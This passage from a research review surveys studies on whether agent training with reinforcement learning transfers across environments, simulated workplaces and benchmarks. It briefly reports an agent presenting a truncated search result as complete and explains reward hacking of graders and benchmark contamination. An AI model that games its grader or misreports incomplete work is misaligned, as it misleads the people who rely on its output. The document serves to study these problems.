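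The researchers conclude that trained agents tend to be overconfident, but they compared trained agents in familiar and unfamiliar environments without comparing them to untrained agents. The failures may be just as common before RL, so this analysis doesn't support Sutskever's suggestion that RL makes models too single-minded.

### Training in several environments

If training in one environment transfers little, training in several might transfer more. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. On average, the model's score in the first environment fell by only about 2 points during training in the second. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.88% to 71.63% after training on SearchQA.

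Training in one environment rarely helped the model in a second. Scores improved in only five of the 20 pairs, and on average they were 2.3 points lower than with training in the second environment alone. After ALFWorld, for example, the model scored 75.59% in BabyAI, compared with 88.79% when it trained only in BabyAI. The paper nevertheless says that training in sequence matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone, and it gives the example of TextCraft, where the model scored 82.50% after WebShop and 80.88% without it.

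Across the paper's full results, scores on the three environments left out of each pair rose by an average of 3.8 points, hardly more than the 3.4 points after training in one environment. Individual results varied widely. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.04%, higher than training in either alone, while training in TextCraft and then BabyAI lowered it to 23.00%. Order also mattered. The TextCraft score was 40.63% after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.00% after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI being the easier of the two, but with so few environments, it's hard to tell whether difficulty or something else about the pair explains the difference.

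They also trained one model in all five environments in turn and another on a random mixture of all five. Both ended with similar scores, although the first showed some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA during the sequence. This shows that one model can become good at five quite different tasks, but it doesn't measure transfer because both models had trained in every environment by the end.

Training in several environments can still help a model with new tasks that combine them. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models on tasks that each involved more than one environment, then tested them on combinations of environments that had not appeared together in training. Success rates rose at all three model sizes. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved on tasks that needed 16 to 28 tool calls, although no training task had needed more than 14. A company that wants an agent to work across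 email, a calendar and a customer database may therefore not have to build training tasks for every combination, but this evidence doesn't show that it can leave any of the three out of training.

### A study that found mostly losses

Liu and colleagues at Meta ran a similar experiment with four environments. Two of them, WebShop and ALFWorld, were also in Xi and colleagues' study. The third, Sokoban, is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target on a small grid. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The fourth, SciWorld, is a simulated laboratory with tasks such as finding out whether a substance conducts electricity.

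Their model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, and a model that starts at zero can't get worse. So they prepared two starting points. The first was the model after 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The second had been through SFT, mainly on expert trajectories from SciWorld, with some of the model's own trajectories from ALFWorld and WebShop. From each starting point they ran 150 steps of GRPO in one environment, three times with different random seeds. These are the success rates in percent:

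| Starting point | Trained in | Held-in gain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After brief WebShop RL | No further training | – | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | +47.2 | held-in | 15.2 | 14.0 | near 0 |
| | WebShop | +23.6 | 10.8 | held-in | 12.8 | near 0 |
| | Sokoban | +36.0 | 20.5 | 15.0 | held-in | near 0 |
| After SFT | No further training | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
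| | ALFWorld | +60.6 | held-in | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | held-in | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | held-in | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | held-in |

Excluding the near-zero SciWorld scores, 16 of the 18 held-out scores fell. The average change was −9.5 points from the first starting point and −4.4 from the second. Both increases were in Sokoban, and the larger was 1.5 points.

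Some of the largest losses may be atypical because they were in a skill the model had only just learned, which may be easy to overwrite. From the first starting point, where the model had just learned to shop in 20 steps of RL, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban. But the ALFWorld score also fell, from 25.8% to 10.8%, after training in WebShop, and the model hadn't received any special preparation for ALFWorld.

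### Which environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that predict how much damage training there does elsewhere, and settled on two. One is the amount of information in each state, which they measured as the average number of characters the agent has to read. The other is the difficulty of planning, measured as the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps. The last column below is the average held-out change for the model that started from SFT:

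| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, which have long states and long attempts, reduced performance in other environments the least. WebShop has long states but needs less planning, and ALFWorld has short states. A possible explanation is that agents learn to pick out what matters from long states and to plan during long tasks, and both skills are useful elsewhere.

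Four environments are very few for testing two predictors, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Only WebShop clearly differs from the others in the number of steps. Because failures count as 50 steps, that number also partly measures how bad the model was at the task initially. SciWorld had a further advantage because most of the SFT examples came from it, so RL there may have changed the model less than RL in a less familiar environment.

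A simpler explanation is that the more a model learns in one environment, the more it loses in others. SciWorld produced both the smallest held-in gain and the smallest held-out loss. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training for longer, and the amount learned does seem to matter. After 240 steps in SciWorld, the held-in gain doubled and the average held-out loss rose from 2.2 to 4.0 points. After 300 steps in Sokoban, the held-in gain reached 68.4 points and the average loss rose from 3.7 to 4.7 points. But training in WebShop produced the same 4.7-point loss with a gain of only 28.7 points, so the amount learned isn't the only factor.

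ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve walking through rooms and handling objects, but the SciWorld score fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld and only to 13.0% after training in Sokoban, a puzzle. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalization from Sokoban, although the score fell in both cases. The result counts against choosing environments by how realistic they look, but *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which presents a simulated company, suggests that realism contributes to transfer.

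### Adding irrelevant text

A correlation across four environments can't show that longer states cause better transfer, so Liu and colleagues changed the states directly. In half of the training attempts, they added text unrelated to the task. An ALFWorld agent might read about a rusty fork near the sink, and a WebShop agent might see advertisements for cardigans. The goals, allowed actions and rewards stayed the same. Liu and colleagues recommend adding more text until it starts to hurt performance in the training environment.

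The extra text improved 11 of 15 held-out scores, and the average gain over all 15 was 2.8 points. After ALFWorld training from the first starting point, the WebShop score was 23.8% with the extra text and 15.2% without it, but the Sokoban score was 11.2% with it and 14.0% without it. Scores in the training environments hardly changed. This is a useful result for a method that takes so little effort, but the extra text mostly made the drops caused by RL smaller. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its level before RL. That was the ALFWorld score after WebShop training from the SFT starting point, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

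Liu and colleagues see the experiment as causal support for their first predictor, but it shows only that distraction during training helps. The agent has to ignore the advertisements, whereas in a naturally rich environment it has to use much of what it reads. Random variation might also help just by making it harder for a model to rely on the exact appearance of its training environment. A test that added relevant information would separate these possibilities.

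### Warm-up and step-by-step reasoning

After RL, scores generally held up better in the environments that earlier SFT had covered, such as WebShop. RL in Sokoban lowered the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without SFT, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The model's own WebShop and ALFWorld trajectories were enough for this, even with the failed ones included.

The SFT examples didn't include Sokoban, and SFT had the opposite effect there. After RL in WebShop, the Sokoban score rose slightly from 12.5% to 12.8% without SFT and fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. If this pattern holds more widely, SFT protects performance on the kinds of work its examples cover but makes losses on other kinds more likely, which is a problem for a company that doesn't know what its customers will ask for. However, the evidence for those losses comes from one puzzle with low scores throughout.

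Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that acted without first writing out their reasoning. These agents sometimes did as well or better in the training environment. From the first starting point, the ALFWorld agent reached 77.0% without reasoning and 73.0% with it. In other environments, leaving out the reasoning usually lowered scores, sometimes to almost nothing. After ALFWorld training from the SFT starting point, the WebShop score was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. The exceptions included agents trained in WebShop, which did better in Sokoban without reasoning from both starting points.

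Their explanation is that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that suit only one environment, whereas written reasoning forces it to consider the situation. This is plausible, but the agents without reasoning also had to do without it during the test. The study gives no scores for the original model under that condition, so part of the gap may have existed before RL. (Liu and colleagues also report many of these effects as percentages, but some of those contradict the success rates, and a few show scores falling by more than 100%, which is impossible.)

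### Why one study found gains and the other losses

The choice of test environments explains part of the difference. Xi and colleagues tested on BabyAI, where training in almost any other environment raised the score, and Liu and colleagues had no similar test. But the two studies also got different results in the environments they share. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by about 6 points at both of Xi and colleagues' model sizes, but lowered it by 19 and 8 points from Liu and colleagues' two starting points. Training in WebShop changed the ALFWorld score by +10 and −2 points in Xi and colleagues' study and by −15 and −5 points in Liu and colleagues' study.

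Differences between the starting models are a more likely cause. Xi and colleagues began with Qwen models that had received no special training in these environments. Such a model can learn some general skills in any environment, such as giving actions in the required form and continuing until the task is finished. Liu and colleagues' models had already practised in at least one of the test environments, so they had fewer general skills left to learn and could lose a recently acquired one. A similar difference in starting models helped to explain the conflicting results on mathematics training. It doesn't explain everything here, because Liu and colleagues' first model lost more than half of its ALFWorld score despite having had no special practice there.

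Environments that share a name also differ in detail. Liu and colleagues' prompts list the allowed actions at every step in all four environments, so a missing list can't have caused their losses. Llama and Qwen models may also respond differently to RL. Nobody has yet trained and tested both models in both sets of environments with the same prompts.

The findings the two studies share are more useful than their averages. In both, the held-out changes are small compared with the held-in gains, vary greatly between pairs of training and test environments, and are sometimes seriously negative. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which generates environments automatically, also found that similarity to the training tasks matters. Its trained model improved by 0.56 on average on new tasks from the families it had trained on and by 0.63 on unseen families of optimization problems, but by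 only 0.24 and 0.16 on families with a different structure of decisions or tighter limits on exploration.

### Training an agent to learn from its own attempts

Ordinary RL rewards an agent for what it does in a single attempt, so the agent brings fixed habits to a different environment. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent how to adapt by using meta-RL, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for improving over several attempts at a task.

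In their method, the agent has up to three attempts from the same starting position. After each failure, it writes a short account of what went wrong and a new plan, which it can read during the next attempt. The model's parameters don't change between attempts, so all the adaptation comes from the text. The method also gives early attempts credit for later success:

credit for an attempt = its own reward + 0.6 × reward of the next attempt + 0.36 × reward of the one after that

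Suppose the agent fails twice and then succeeds, earning a reward of 10. If we ignore a further discount for steps within an attempt, the third attempt gets credit of 10, the second gets 6 and the first gets 3.6. In ordinary RL, both failures would get 0. Training can therefore reinforce an early attempt that fails but reveals where things are, as well as a useful note about it.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on four of ALFWorld's six kinds of household task, and tested it on the other two. In one, the agent had to cool an object and put it somewhere. In the other, it had to find and place two objects. These are the success rates in percent:

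| Method | Cool and place | Place two objects |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary RL | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Meta-RL | 81.0 | 50.2 |

Ordinary RL transferred well here, gaining about 15 points on both kinds of task, and Meta-RL gained roughly twice as much or more. But the tasks were new only within a familiar environment. The house, commands and observations stayed the same, and one training task, heating an object and putting it somewhere, was close to the test task of cooling one. The table also doesn't show how many attempts each agent had, and Meta-RL's advantage depends on having several. In WebShop, Meta-RL succeeded on 67.8% of tasks with one attempt and 89.1% with up to three, compared with 73.4% and 75.2% for the best ordinary RL method.

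Access to notes alone doesn't explain the advantage. When Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary RL agent the same record of its earlier attempts, its score after three attempts rose by about 4 points in Sokoban and fell by about 1 in WebShop, still well behind the agent trained with notes in both. An agent apparently has to train with the notes to make good use of them. This training took about twice as long, since attempts that build on one another can't run in parallel.

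*LatentGym* (2026) used a related method, training an 8-billion-parameter model on sequences of related tasks so that it could work out a hidden pattern and use it later in the sequence. The study trained the model in three of four environments, which included Hangman and guessing a number, and tested it in the fourth, leaving out a different one each time. Total reward rose in all four test environments, by 14% on average. The comparison was with the untrained model, so ordinary RL in the same three environments might also have produced some of the gain. *Connect the Dots* (2026) also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on sequences of tasks and reported some improvement, which it called preliminary, in environments the model hadn't trained in.

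### Small models in simple worlds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models people use at work. Larger models know more before RL begins, so they might transfer better because a new environment resembles something familiar, or worse because they learn the peculiarities of the training environment more thoroughly. The published comparisons don't settle this, and later work has often used models of similar size. *State2State* (August 2026) again used ALFWorld and SciWorld, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

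In a larger experiment, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's action. The RL used only responses from a computer terminal, and the model's score there rose by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for calls to external tools. Relative to the gain in the training environment, these improvements were much larger than those Xi and colleagues found. But the scores measure only prediction, and a model that can predict that a command will produce an error message may not know which command to use.

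The environments are also simple. WebShop has two commands, Sokoban has four, and a program can always check whether the agent succeeded. Transfer between these environments could be weaker than transfer between two office jobs, because office jobs share documents, spreadsheets and email. It could also be stronger, because the environments lack most of what makes office work difficult.

With so few environments, one unusual pair of training and test environments can also change the overall result. Without the effect of BabyAI training on WebShop, the average held-out gain of Xi and colleagues' larger model would have been 4.6 points instead of 3.4. The 3.4-point average is therefore a poor guide to how much transfer to expect from a company's collection of hundreds of environments.

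Evidence from bigger models and more realistic tasks is starting to appear. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks, and the model's scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. The experiment differed from earlier ones in the model, the quality of the tasks and how similar the training and test tasks were, so it can't show which of these affected the results.

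## Training agents in simulated workplaces

Surge AI, which sells training data and environments, built a simulation much closer to a real workplace than WebShop or ALFWorld and trained a large model in it. The company's researchers report in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (February 2026) that the model also got better at tasks with tools it hadn't trained on. They attribute this improvement to the quality, variety and realism of the simulation.

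### A simulated computer shop

The agent works in customer support at Corecraft Computers, a fictional online retailer of PC parts. The shop's records hold more than 2,500 entities of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranty policies, promotions and rules about which parts fit together. The agent has 23 tools for searching the records or changing them, for instance by processing a return. Answering one customer can require following links from an order to the compatibility rules, the warranty and a current promotion. Surge also made the data messy, like real company data. Timestamps conflict, records have gaps, and searches can cut off their results without warning.

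Experts in the field wrote the tasks and a rubric for each one. A typical criterion requires the response to point out that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. When the agent finishes, a language model checks its final response against the rubric. In training, the reward is the share of criteria the response meets, so a response that meets six of eight scores 0.75. In the published results, a task counts as passed only if the response meets every criterion. Partial credit helps GRPO because a group of attempts that all fail can still produce an update if some meet more criteria than others.

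The tasks were hard for the models of early 2026, and the highest pass rate was 30.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a certain product. The search tool returns at most ten results per call, and GPT-5.2 had set that limit explicitly in its request. It received exactly ten orders, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the complete list. A full page of results that stops in the middle of the month strongly suggests that there are more. But no tool call failed, so a grader needs the full list to penalize the mistake. Surge doesn't report whether training corrected this behavior.

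Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, going through the tasks once. On 150 new tasks from the same shop, its pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.5 and level with GPT-5.1.

Surge then tested the model on outside benchmarks. Two are parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls software functions correctly. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications. These are the scores in percent:

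| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | One function call | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL Parallel | Several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for an online shop | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks in many applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting, because managing server clusters or grading coursework has little to do with selling PC parts. The gain on Toolathlon was 60% as large as the gain in the shop, compared with less than 10% in Xi and colleagues' experiments with small models. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

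### Reliability and reach

Surge ran every Toolathlon task three times, which makes it possible to separate two kinds of improvement:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Pass@3 (at least one success in three) | 29.6% (32 tasks) | 35.2% (38 tasks) |
| Pass^3 (three successes in three) | 9.3% (10 tasks) | 17.6% (19 tasks) |

Training raised the number of tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) from 32 to 38, and the number it solved in all three from 10 to 19. The gain in reliability matters more to anyone who wants to use an agent, since practitioners in a survey that Surge cites named reliability as their main difficulty. The rise in pass@3 is only weak evidence on whether RL teaches new abilities, because three attempts are far too few to test that.

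The trained agent also took more turns per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, which Surge interprets as more careful checking. Surge also says the gains were broadest in types of task that resemble Corecraft's in structure, but the published breakdown gives only the trained model's scores, so readers cannot see where it improved. It scored 37.8% on data analysis and finance, 30.3% on online shops and 8.3% on the note-taking application Notion, which had only four tasks.

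The evidence that this training run helped is fairly good, because none of the outside benchmarks belongs to Surge and the Toolathlon scores came from that benchmark's own private evaluation service. The evidence that realism was the reason is much weaker. Surge trained one model, in one run, in one environment that combined expert rubrics, varied tasks and realistic workflows. Any of these might explain the transfer, and so might simple practice at calling tools. The researchers list a comparison with degraded versions of the environment, and tests of other models, as future work. Surge also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells expert-built environments.

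### A thousand shops at 57 cents each

For *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 scenarios, such as a shopping platform or a travel service. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, then a database to support them, sample records, about 35 tools and code to check the results. If a piece of code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

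The cost was about $57 per hundred environments, while Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a single copy of a website costs around $20,000. The cheap environments are also much worse. In a sample of 100, two reviewing models found bugs in 74% and 83% of the environments, and classified 12% to 14% of the tasks as impossible to complete because of the bugs.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in 526 of the environments, and all three still improved on all three outside benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCL. Most of that gain came from easy tasks, with its score rising by 26.7 points on those needing the fewest function calls and by 1.1 on those needing the most. The model also got worse at recognizing when no function suited the request. The likely cause is a reward for correctly formatted calls, which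 in practice penalized refusing to make one.

Amazon trained a larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in the same environments. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages of training, the fifth of which was RL in Wang and colleagues' environments. The Amazon team first removed tasks that neither a strong model nor its own model ever solved, then tasks that were too easy or too hard to learn from, which left about 2,000 of the original 10,000. A program checked whether each attempt succeeded.

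This stage raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses 36 real tool servers, from 34.95% to 42.75%, and the score on τ²-Bench Retail from 74.0% to 83.8%. Scores on tests without tools held steady or improved, including graduate-level science (from 73.4% to 76.4%) and programming (from 71.2% to 73.4%). This is further reason to doubt Sutskever's suggestion that RL itself makes models worse at ordinary things, although the evidence comes from a single run.

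Several studies happen to have used τ²-Bench Retail, so their results can stand side by side:

| Training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 1,000 expert-written tasks | GLM 4.6 | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Synthetic environments, about 2,000 tasks | Rufus-Air before its agent stages | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| 526 synthetic environments | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 20.0 | 30.3 |
| 526 synthetic environments | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 34.4 | 41.2 |
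| 526 synthetic environments | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 65.4 | 63.6 |

The synthetic environments contain no customers, yet in three of four cases they improved customer service about as much as a detailed simulation of a support desk did. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and test details differ, including which model plays the customer. Before any RL, Rufus-Air had also gone through SFT on nine million examples. About 40% of them were general agent tasks, and one of the datasets is called AReaL-tau2-data. Chang and colleagues searched for copied test questions and found none from τ²-Bench, but their model may still have practised very similar conversations, in which case RL in the synthetic environments could have brought out a skill that SFT had taught.

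### More environments or more kinds of environment

Wang and colleagues also trained their smallest model in different numbers of environments. Training in 10 made it much worse than no training, training in 100 made it substantially better, and training in 526 improved it further. They suggest that the model trained in 10 environments overfitted to their peculiarities.

In *Agent-World*, a project of Renmin University and ByteDance, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve over a wider range. They built 1,978 environments around databases that an agent had collected from the web. As they increased the number used in training from zero to 1,978, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score in four areas rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with smaller gains after that. Not all of the rise can be attributed to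 RL, because the curve starts from the untrained model and the final version had also been trained to imitate 40,000 trajectories from a stronger ByteDance model.

Dong and colleagues also retested Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. They measured an 8-point improvement on τ²-Bench, close to the 7 points Wang and colleagues had measured. On a newer version of BFCL, which adds web search and memory, the model scored 40.4% before training and 40.0% after, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured a 12-point gain on the older version. A gain on one version of a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of improvement on the next version, and even weaker evidence of improvement at a job.

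Adding environments usually adds variety too. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by varying the number of distinct worlds while keeping the total at 64 environments and the amount of computation fixed. The setups ranged from 64 variants of a single world, such as one code repository, to eight variants each of eight worlds. On software tasks in unfamiliar worlds, the success rate rose from 18.0% with one world to 26.1% with eight. Tasks in websites and other applications showed the same trend. Changing an environment's content but not its structure helped very little. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for agents, likewise argues that diversity determines whether adding environments helps.

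These results make the environment counts in developers' reports hard to interpret. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) has 64,900 environments covering 14 kinds of application, but it builds a complete environment around each task. If Corecraft were counted the same way, its one shop would be 1,000 environments. Three Qwen models trained on trajectories from Cowork-Gym improved on average across six agent benchmarks. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek built thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model but released neither the environments nor the method for making them. Outsiders also can't check whether the same curves hold for the leading closed models.

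### Better feedback in a single benchmark

Changing what an agent learns from its failures can improve transfer, as can variety in training. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEAL*, using just 400 training tasks from one part of BFCL. In one task, a user wants to know the cost of a flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The agent guesses the airport codes, gets a message that no route is available, and tells the user that there is no direct flight. Ordinary RL gives this attempt a reward of zero, which doesn't indicate that the guessed codes caused the failure.

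SEAL uses fixed rules to label what went wrong at each turn, such as a missing call or a wrong change to a record. These labels select general hints for later attempts, such as resolving a stated prerequisite before trying again. They also change how strongly each attempt affects the training update, with failures that have a clear cause generally counting more. The tasks, tools and final rewards stay the same, and the agent gets no hints at test time. In one task, the trained agent looked up the correct codes and found the fare without a hint.

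For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the results in percent were:

| Test | No training | Ordinary RL | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the training benchmark | 14.0 | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| BFCL V4, web search and memory | 9.2 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| τ²-Bench, three subjects | 16.1 | 17.2 | 20.8 |

Ordinary RL more than doubled the score on the training benchmark but added about one point elsewhere, similar to Xi and colleagues' results in games. SEAL's gains elsewhere were roughly three to four times as large, but were still small compared with its 26-point gain on the training benchmark. A version of SEAL whose hints and weights didn't adapt to the agent's failures reached 34.8% on the training benchmark, so some of the benefit comes from giving the agent more information during training. Each figure comes from one training run, and the differences elsewhere are small enough that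 repeat runs might change them noticeably.

### Office documents and spreadsheets

Two projects from autumn 2026 tested trained models on GDPval, a benchmark in which a model produces the kind of files that professionals give to clients or colleagues, such as a consultant's report. This work is quite different from making function calls or chatting with customers.

*WorkRover* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates workspaces full of files and applications, along with tasks and graders. When an attempt exposed a fault in an environment, the system tested combinations of repairs and kept the smallest one that worked. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, trained in these environments, gained 26 percentage points on JobBench, a set of occupational tasks, and 413 points on GDPval's second version, which uses the Elo scale from chess. By the usual Elo formula,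 a judge would prefer the trained model's work over the original's about 92% of the time.

Before RL, however, the model had imitated 30,115 successful trajectories from a Qwen model about eleven times its size, so these totals don't measure what RL added. GRPO gives every turn in a trajectory the same credit. WorkRover supplements this by checking the workspace before and after each turn. A turn that made progress earns extra credit, which it shares with earlier turns whose results it used. Tool errors and pointless repetition incur small penalties. In a controlled comparison starting from the same SFT model, adding these turn-level adjustments did better than plain GRPO on all five benchmarks.

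In the other project, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 for Surge on questions about long professional PDFs (*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, 2026). Experts wrote the questions from their own recent work. Each question needs a single written answer and no tools, whereas GDPval requires many steps and tools. The first round of training was self-distillation. The model wrote an answer, then scored the words of that answer again while shown an expert-style critique of an earlier attempt. Training moved the model towards what it would have written with that critique. Two rounds of RL followed.

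| Measure | Before | After self-distillation | After first RL round | After second RL round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF questions fully correct | 11.0% | 13.0% | 24.5% | – |
| Mean GDPval score | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.746 |
| GDPval tasks with no credit (of 220) | 54 | 10 | 29 | 10 |
| GDPval tasks with at least 90% of points | 43 | 55 | 72 | 53 |

Nearly all of the rise in the mean GDPval score came during self-distillation, before any RL, and most of it came from tasks that had previously earned no credit. Among tasks with at least some credit, the mean rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. The first RL round produced many more near-perfect results but also brought back some complete failures, and the second round reversed both changes. The mean score hides these changes, and which version is better depends on whether an employer cares more about excellent work or about avoiding complete failures.

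GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, graded both the attempts during RL and the final GDPval work. Some of the improvement from RL may therefore come from learning what this grader scores highly. That can't explain the gain from self-distillation, which didn't use the grader's scores.

None of these projects, from Corecraft to WorkRover, measured performance on paid work. GDPval comes closest because its tasks imitate real assignments, but no client had requested the files, and Mehta and colleagues used a model with a rubric to judge them.

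### How much realism matters

Surge's case for realism is in tension with Liu and colleagues' finding that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, hurt performance on other tasks less than training in a simulated house did. Neither study varied realism alone. Liu and colleagues also mostly compared performance losses in small models, so their result is weak evidence about what would help a model the size of GLM 4.6.

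Another comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They trained models on the same tasks with the same tools, using code and a database to produce the tools' responses in one version and GPT-5 to generate them in the other. The code-run version gave better results at all three model sizes on all three benchmarks. On BFCL, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 after training with the code-run version, 52.5 after training with the GPT-5 version, and 53.8 without training. An environment apparently needs to be consistent, so that an order placed in one step still exists in the next. But this isn't evidence that lifelike detail helps, since both versions simulated the same invented businesses.

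Results from the synthetic environments suggest that a model can learn to use tools well without realistic environments built by experts. The evidence is weaker for long and difficult work. The synthetic tasks took a capable model only 8.5 steps on average, and the gains nearly vanished on BFCL's hardest tasks. Corecraft's training, however, helped on Toolathlon, where tasks take around 20 turns. Perhaps inexpensive environments are enough to teach correct tool use, and detailed ones are worth their price for teaching an agent to keep track of a long job. This is a guess, because nobody has tested both kinds of training on the same model.

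Training models on altered versions of Corecraft could settle much of the argument over whether transfer comes from the environment's resemblance to an office or from the complexity of its records. One version would give every product, customer and tool a meaningless name but keep all the links, gaps and cut-off searches. Another would keep the familiar names and remove those complications. Models trained on the first version should do worse if resemblance causes the transfer, and models trained on the second should do worse if complexity does. A third group would train on the same number of tasks spread over hundreds of synthetic environments, to test whether building one company carefully is worth the money.

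Every version would need the same starting model, the same amount of training and several runs. Corecraft's total gain on Toolathlon is about seven tasks out of 108, and the differences between versions would probably be smaller, so the final test would need many more than 108 tasks. It should also include work that resembles none of the training environments, judged by people who would normally pay for it.

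## Environments and benchmarks that resemble each other too closely

Gains from training in simulated workplaces are measured on benchmarks, and a benchmark score can rise by more than the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks from some kind of office work, and a model that can do half of that work scores 50. One way to raise the score is contamination, where the training data contains solutions to benchmark tasks. If it contains solutions to 20 of the tasks and the model recalls them all, the model gains the 10 it would otherwise have failed and scores 60, although it is no better at the work. Another is benchmark-shaped training, where the developer trains the model in environments that copy the benchmark's format and type of task. The model might then score 65 but manage only 53% of the same work when it arrives in another form, so part of the gain is real.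 Reward hacking can also raise the score. If the grader accepts wrong results for a tenth of the tasks the original model fails, that model scores 55, and RL with the same grader can push the score higher by rewarding those wrong results.

### Test answers in the training data

One way to detect contamination is to show a model part of a test question and see whether it can write the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Meta's Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer test, neither model completed any.

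This affects research on RL, because earlier studies had found that even random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores. Much of that apparent gain came from the model adapting to the chat format, since before any RL it had scored about as well on questions without that format. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards reliably improved its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B. Several of the transfer studies described earlier trained Qwen models, so some of their gains on older mathematics tests may come from recall.

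The problem has continued in newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four models that had only been pre-trained keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. This correction is harsh, because the models could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

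For coding agents, the most studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the description of an issue and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent resolved the issue without breaking anything else. Both the projects and the original fixes are public.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed how the code looked without changing what it did. They reworded the issues, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and renamed files, classes and functions throughout each project, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". Four models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming caused most of the drop. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

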